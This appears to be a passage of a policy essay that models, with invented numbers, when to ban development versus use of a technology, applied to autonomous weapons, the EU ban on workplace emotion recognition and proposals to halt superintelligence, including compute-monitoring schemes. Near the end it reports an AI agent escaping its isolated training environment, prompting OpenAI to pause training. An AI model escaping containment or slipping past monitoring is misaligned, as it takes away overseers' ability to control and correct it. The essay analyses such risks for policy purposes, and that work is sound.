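| Serious harm, failing systems often used | 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Modest harm, failing systems seldom used | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Serious harm, failing systems seldom used | 10 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.29 |

The last row differs from the first only in *d*. If inspectors could reliably keep bad systems out of service, the case for a ban would be much weaker, even if the technology were no better and its failures just as harmful. Human Rights Watch's warning that armies will field "substandard" weapons to keep up with their rivals is a claim about *d*, and it may support a ban more strongly than anything the organization says about the limits of machines.

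The calculation also shows why "never" is an attractive claim for advocates of a ban. If *p* is exactly 0, permission is worth −*dH*, so a ban is better whenever there is any chance of harm, and advocates don't have to estimate the benefit or the size of the harm. If *p* is above 0, the decision depends on all the other numbers.

A third choice is to wait. Suppose the government leaves the technology legal, learns whether it works, and bans it if it doesn't. Suppose also that nobody is harmed during the wait, but there is a chance *c* that the technology will by then be too entrenched to ban. Waiting is then worth *pB* − *c*(1 − *p*)*dH*. With the first set of numbers and *p* at 60%, that is 6 − 8*c*, so waiting is better than an immediate ban unless *c* is above 75%. Waiting does so well here because of its option value, and *c* represents Collingridge's dilemma.

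The result is very different if the possible harm is enormous. If *H* is 40,000 instead of 40, waiting is worth 6 − 8,000*c*, so an immediate ban is better if the chance of being too late exceeds about 1 in 1,300. This is the reasoning behind the call to act early on superintelligence. The conclusion depends heavily on *H*, which nobody has measured.

### What the model leaves out

A ban is worth 0 only if other countries respect it. A country that gives up a weapon while its rivals keep theirs may be worse off than before. In the first example, with *p* at 60%, permission was worth −2, so a ban worth −3 because of lost security would be the worse choice. But if permission starts an arms race, armies may rush failing weapons into service. Raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the value of permission from −2 to −8.4. Rivalry can therefore be a reason for or against a ban, depending on whether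 a treaty would restrain the rivals too.

The model also treats success as all or nothing. Anderson and Waxman expect a weapon to be lawful in some places and unlawful in others, so *p*, and perhaps the rule, would differ between submarines and city streets.

People also disagree about what counts as a benefit or a harm. Someone who thinks that killing by machine violates human dignity sees a wrong even when the weapon works perfectly. If that wrong outweighs the benefit of 10, permitting the weapon is the worse choice at every value of *p*. This is how the model represents an in-principle argument. The benefits and harms may also fall on different people, which a single total hides. The country that uses the weapon keeps its soldiers safe, while the civilians at risk usually live somewhere else.

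A further problem is that *H* depends heavily on how we count harms in the distant future. Economists usually reduce the value of a future loss by a fixed percentage for each year until it happens. Gardiner repeats an example about Denmark, where all the real estate was worth about 238 billion dollars. At a rate of 5% a year, losing all of it in 500 years would count as a loss of about 6 dollars today. Using such a rate for the risks of superintelligence would remove most of the harm to later generations from *H*.

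Finally, nobody knows *p*. The record of earlier claims gives a rough estimate at best, and it contains little about anything resembling superintelligence. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. One is that people can't assign precise probabilities and so should decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is that bad outcomes deserve extra attention even when people know the odds. The model includes neither, since it weights each outcome only by its probability.

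There are rules for choosing without *p*, but they disagree. Maximin favours the ban in every row of the table, because a ban can't do worse than 0 and permission can. Minimax regret means choosing the option that you could regret least. A government loses *B* if it bans a technology that would have worked, and can expect to lose *dH* if it permits one that fails, so this rule favours a ban only when *dH* is larger than *B*. That is true in the first row of the table, where *dH* is 20 and *B* is 10, but not in the other two, where *dH* is 1 and 4.

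The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret for precaution because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Two governments could therefore accept the same facts and both sincerely claim to be cautious, even though one banned a technology that the other allowed.

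## Choosing between a ban on development and a ban on use

So far "a ban" has meant a law that prevents both the benefit and the harm. Real laws have to be more specific. A legislature can forbid researching how to make something, building it, owning it, selling it or using it, and it can do so permanently, until a set date, or until somebody meets a condition.

### Where to stop, and for how long

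Past treaties have banned weapons at different stages. The protocol on blinding lasers covers use and transfer, while the Biological Weapons Convention also covers development and production. The treaty that made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone forbids even research on nuclear explosives, and 43 states had ratified it by August 2022 (Zając 2022, *Beyond Deadlock*).

A ban on development also blocks harmless work, because the same research can lead to many products. A ban on use is more precise, but it relies on people not to use something they already have.

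A ban's duration matters most when people can't agree. A ban with an end date lapses, as the balloon declaration did, unless its supporters get it renewed. A permanent ban continues unless its opponents get it repealed, and a conditional one continues until somebody shows the condition is met. Where states decide by consensus, as in the weapons talks, a single government could block either a renewal or a repeal, so the wording of the end clause may determine whether the ban continues.

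The argument for a ban should determine how long it lasts. A contingent argument supports a ban only until the technology becomes good enough, whereas an in-principle argument supports a permanent one. Zając, a philosopher who opposes a complete ban on autonomous weapons, chooses durations in roughly this way. He would permanently forbid states to give such weapons control of nuclear arms, because none of the arguments for autonomy apply there. For most other restrictions, including one on machines that target people, he proposes renewable moratoria of several years, because he thinks nobody can know whether engineers will solve the hardest legal problems. He calls confidence in either answer "irresponsible speculation".

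### Forbidding the experiment

A development ban, unlike a use ban, prohibits the work that could disprove the prediction used to justify it. For example, an advocate might call for one after predicting that machines will never tell soldiers from civilians. If everyone obeyed the ban, weapons might still fail at this task fifty years later, and supporters could mistake that for evidence that the prediction was right.

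In *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.* (The New Republic), Anderson and Waxman call it "especially pernicious" to ban research and development of autonomous weapons "before knowing what benefits they might offer". They also warn that a research ban would stop law-abiding states from developing autonomous defences against states that ignore it.

Human Rights Watch argues that, whether research succeeds or only half succeeds, many countries would be reluctant to give up the resulting weapon once it was in their arsenals, especially if a competitor had it. In 2016 it also considered a rule that would permit autonomous weapons only in certain places or for certain purposes. It predicted that armies would be tempted to break such a rule in the heat of battle, and that a repressive government or an armed group might override the programming that enforced these limits. Monitors would have to investigate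 every use to see whether it was legal, whereas under a complete ban any use would be illegal.

The prediction about temptation is plausible, and would be just as plausible if machines were certain to become good at the task one day. The point about monitoring is weaker. A drone that waits for an operator's command may differ only in software from one that chooses its own targets, so an inspector would not know which kind they had found.

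A development ban also wouldn't stop all the relevant research. WARBENCH tested legal judgment on written scenarios without building a weapon, and other researchers can test whether software recognises a tank in old footage. But a written test can't show how a complete weapon behaves when an enemy is trying to fool it, which is the evidence people would most want before lifting a ban.

### How narrow is "development"?

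Some critics worried that a development ban would cover any component that could end up in an autonomous weapon, and so hold back useful technology such as self-driving cars. Human Rights Watch replied that its proposed ban would apply only to work on technology that could be used "exclusively" for fully autonomous weapons and to work "explicitly intended" for them. Civilian robots and remotely controlled drones would remain legal, but a state could not commission an autonomous weapon or take steps to convert other technology into one.

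Under this definition, a company could develop software that recognises trucks for a toll road. The same work would be illegal if a defence ministry ordered it for a weapon that fires without human intervention.

Under this definition, the ban would forbid work on Arkin's ethical governor, the program meant to stop an autonomous weapon from firing unlawfully, when that work is explicitly intended for such a weapon. The ban would therefore stop some of the research most directly aimed at making these weapons lawful, while still allowing civilian research that happened to make them more capable.

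An army could avoid the problem by developing the governor to advise the operator of a remotely controlled drone, which Human Rights Watch would allow. Engineers would learn a lot about whether the governor worked. But the drone might then need only a small software change to become autonomous. The treaty would forbid that change, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

Human Rights Watch wants a ban on development "even if it is a narrow one", partly because it would stigmatize development as well as use. A ban this narrow would sacrifice less knowledge than Anderson and Waxman fear. It would also offer less protection than people might expect from a "development ban", because much of the technology would exist anyway.

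### Adding a third option to the model

A government can permit a technology, ban it completely, or allow research but ban use until the technology works. Unlike waiting, the third option forbids use from the start, so it delays the benefits even if everything goes well.

The chance of success *p*, the benefit *B* and the harm *H* are as before. Let *delay* be the share of the benefit that is left after the wait, so that 0.8 means a loss of one fifth. Let *leak* be the chance that the use ban breaks and people use a failing system. The third option is then worth

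*p* × *delay* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *leak* × *H*

With the invented values *p* = 0.6, *delay* = 0.8, *B* = 10 and *H* = 40, the expected benefit of a ban on use is 4.8. If *leak* is 0.1, the expected harm is 1.6, so the ban on use is worth 3.2. That is better than a development ban, which is worth 0, and better than immediate permission, which is worth −2 if the chance *d* of people using a failing system is 0.5. If *leak* is 0.4, the expected harm rises to 6.4 and the ban on use is worth −1.6, so the development ban is better. The two bans are worth the same when *leak* is 0.3.

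The next table keeps the other numbers fixed and gives the values of *p* for which each option is best.

| *leak* | Ban development | Allow research, ban use | Permit use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | *p* below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.89 | above 0.89 |
| 0.2 | *p* below 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.86 | above 0.86 |
| 0.3 | *p* below 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.4 | *p* below 0.67 | never best | above 0.67 |

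In the last row, the middle option, a use ban, is never the best choice. It gives up a fifth of the benefit, so it would have to cut the chance of misuse by more than a fifth, but it lowers that chance from 0.5 to 0.4, which is exactly a fifth.

The first row shows how much more an advocate has to establish to justify banning research than to justify banning use. With a *leak* of 0.1, banning use is better than permitting it even if AI has an 85% chance of success. Banning research as well is justified only if the chance is below a third. So someone who only wants to keep a weapon out of service doesn't need to claim that AI will never succeed, or even that it will probably fail.

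If *p* is 0, research brings no benefit, and only the harm from the leak remains. The third option is then worth −*leak* × *H*, or −4 in the first row, and a development ban is better however small the leak is. "Never" therefore matters most as an argument against research, because an advocate who can establish it doesn't have to estimate how often a use ban would fail.

The model is too favorable to the development ban in one respect, because it leaves out the chance that somebody breaks the ban. If there were a 5% chance that somebody secretly built and used a failing system, the development ban would have a value of −0.8 at *p* = 0.6, and the third option would be best for any *leak* up to 0.35.

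For superintelligence, *leak* has to include accidents during the research. With *H* at 40,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the third option is better than a perfectly effective development ban only if *leak* is below 3 in 10,000. So a campaigner could accept a 60% chance that superintelligence would be controllable and still oppose the research.

### Europe's rule on emotion recognition

The European Union chose the middle option for emotion recognition. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, forbids companies to sell, put into service or use AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition took effect in February 2025. Such systems remain legal in most other settings, under stricter rules.

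The Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, nor to most research and testing before a product goes on the market. The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory can therefore train a program on volunteers' faces, but an employer can't rely on the product-testing exemption to try out a commercial product on its staff.

The European Commission's first draft would only have required companies to notify users and protect their data. According to Sharma, campaigners objected that this risked "legitimising" a practice with little scientific basis. American groups that shared their doubts disagreed about how far to go. The AI Now Institute thought the technology might not be valid at all, but proposed banning it only in high-stakes decisions and letting research continue. The Brookings Institution wanted federal law enforcement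 to stop using it, but saw "plausible valuable contributions" that deserved more research. The Center for AI and Digital Policy recommended an outright ban.

Although legislators cited weak science, better science would not automatically lift the European ban. A company with a perfectly accurate product still could not sell it for monitoring pupils' moods unless it persuaded legislators to amend the Act or showed that the product had a medical or safety purpose. The Act's preamble also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education, an objection that greater accuracy would not remove.

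Banning employers from using emotion-recognition software is a reasonable choice even for someone who thinks that software will never read emotions from faces. A court can punish an employer that breaks the ban and order it to stop, so the law can tolerate more violations than it could with a weapon or an AI that nobody can switch off.

### Moratoria on autonomous weapons

In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns asked every state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring, transferring and using lethal autonomous robots. It would have lasted until states agreed on an international framework for them, so it could have ended without proof that the robots obeyed the law of war. Because the moratorium covered testing, negotiators would also have had less evidence about the weapons.

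Arkin, who expects robots to eventually behave better than soldiers, also preferred a moratorium to a ban. He wanted it to last at least until people had agreed on definitions and found out whether the technology could bring humanitarian benefits. He was not opposed to a ban if the technology couldn't reduce civilian casualties. Researchers would have to be free to continue their work to show whether it could. This is a considerable concession from someone who believes in the technology, because the weapons would stay out of service until the evidence came in.

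Zając proposes three moratoriums. The first, on targeting people, would still let machines attack tanks, warships and aircraft, where he thinks most of the military advantage lies. The second would cover very small weapons, which terrorists could smuggle. The third would cover "in-combat learning", in which a weapon changes its own algorithms as it gains experience in battle. A weapon that learns this way might pick up behaviour that nobody has tested for legality. He admits that violations would be hard to detect.

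Zając says that permitting an action before somebody has shown that machines can do it lawfully is "not an option". That puts the burden of proof on the army that wants to use the weapon. But when a renewable moratorium with a fixed term expires, the burden shifts to those who want to keep the ban. If governments failed to agree on a renewal, the weapon would become legal again even if nobody had shown that it could act lawfully. A moratorium that renewed automatically until states accepted the evidence would fit his argument better, but a state that disliked the weapons could then reject good evidence indefinitely.

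### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported the Future of Life Institute's statement on 22 October 2025. In a 2023 open letter, the institute had asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* contrasts the letter's specific policy and time frame with the new statement, which has a broad coalition behind it but sets no date.

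The prohibition would remain until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Developers would in effect have to convince both scientists and the public. The proposal would have the legal effect of a moratorium, although the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

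How long the prohibition lasted would depend on what scientists meant by "safely". Yoshua Bengio, another signatory and a pioneer of deep learning, said that researchers must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". If that meant a 100% guarantee, the impossibility results surveyed by Brcic and Yampolskiy suggest that nobody could provide one, and the prohibition would be permanent. If scientists accepted a very small risk, it might end one day. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could not understand or control. On his view no evidence could satisfy the first condition, so he was in effect supporting a permanent ban.

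The second condition, public support, depends partly on the first. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Many of them might change their minds if scientists did agree. The poll also found that 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from this that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that 95% could include people who had no opinion. A law would have to specify who measured public support and what question they asked.

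### What it would take to stop development

The statement doesn't explain how to enforce the prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides a detailed design for doing so. It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their agreement would begin with the United States and China and might last for decades.

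One proposal would prohibit training any AI system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models. To enforce the limits, governments would find and track the specialised chips that training requires. Anyone with more than 16 chips of a leading type (about 500,000 dollars' worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

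Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They point out that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years, below the level at which the agreement requires any monitoring. Eventually, ordinary home computers could be dangerous. A single invention can also speed up the decline. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations by a factor of about seven.

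In the model, *leak* grows every year that research continues. This is a better reason for restricting research than any in the weapons debate. It depends on the trend continuing and on governments being able to monitor what may be tens of thousands of researchers, but not on the claim that nobody will ever control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would make exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but expect the restrictions to be fairly broad within AI. They also concede that the monitoring could help an authoritarian government, though they think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of this.

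The proposal leaves open the exact conditions for lifting the agreement. Possible conditions include a research field with years of success at making AI pursue the goals people intend, and an established consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence. Researchers would therefore have to prove that their methods work, and a council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

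The problem of forbidden experiments is worse for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in more capable systems, at a level where people could not recover from a failure. Years of success with weaker systems would then be poor evidence about superintelligence, and the ban would rightly prevent anyone from building a superintelligent system to get better evidence. Scientists would need a theory that let them predict how stronger systems would behave from experiments on weaker ones.

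### The proposals of late 2026

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

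Altman and Brockman propose a series of conditional limits on development, with the burden of proof on the developer. They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

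Downes is right about the text as it stands, since a limit doesn't stop anybody without a number or someone to judge whether it has been crossed. But the idea could become a real restriction if governments supplied both. A recent incident at OpenAI shows why the limits should apply before release. The company said that in September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment. A ban on using or selling the model would not have prevented that escape.

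Members of the US Congress have focused more on release. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the draft SAFE AI Act, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs also described a "targeted" emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The burden would then shift to the government, which would presumably have to show that the danger existed.

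*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with two other bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the clearest rule about proof, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the SAFE AI draft would require companies to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

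A leaked draft bill from the AI company Anthropic would have required much more of the government, letting it block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company said it would revise the draft. The difference from the MONITOR Act matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. A licensing law keeps such a model off the market until its developer has made a case for it, but the leaked draft would have let the developer release it and keep it available until the government had made a case that it posed a threat on that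 scale.
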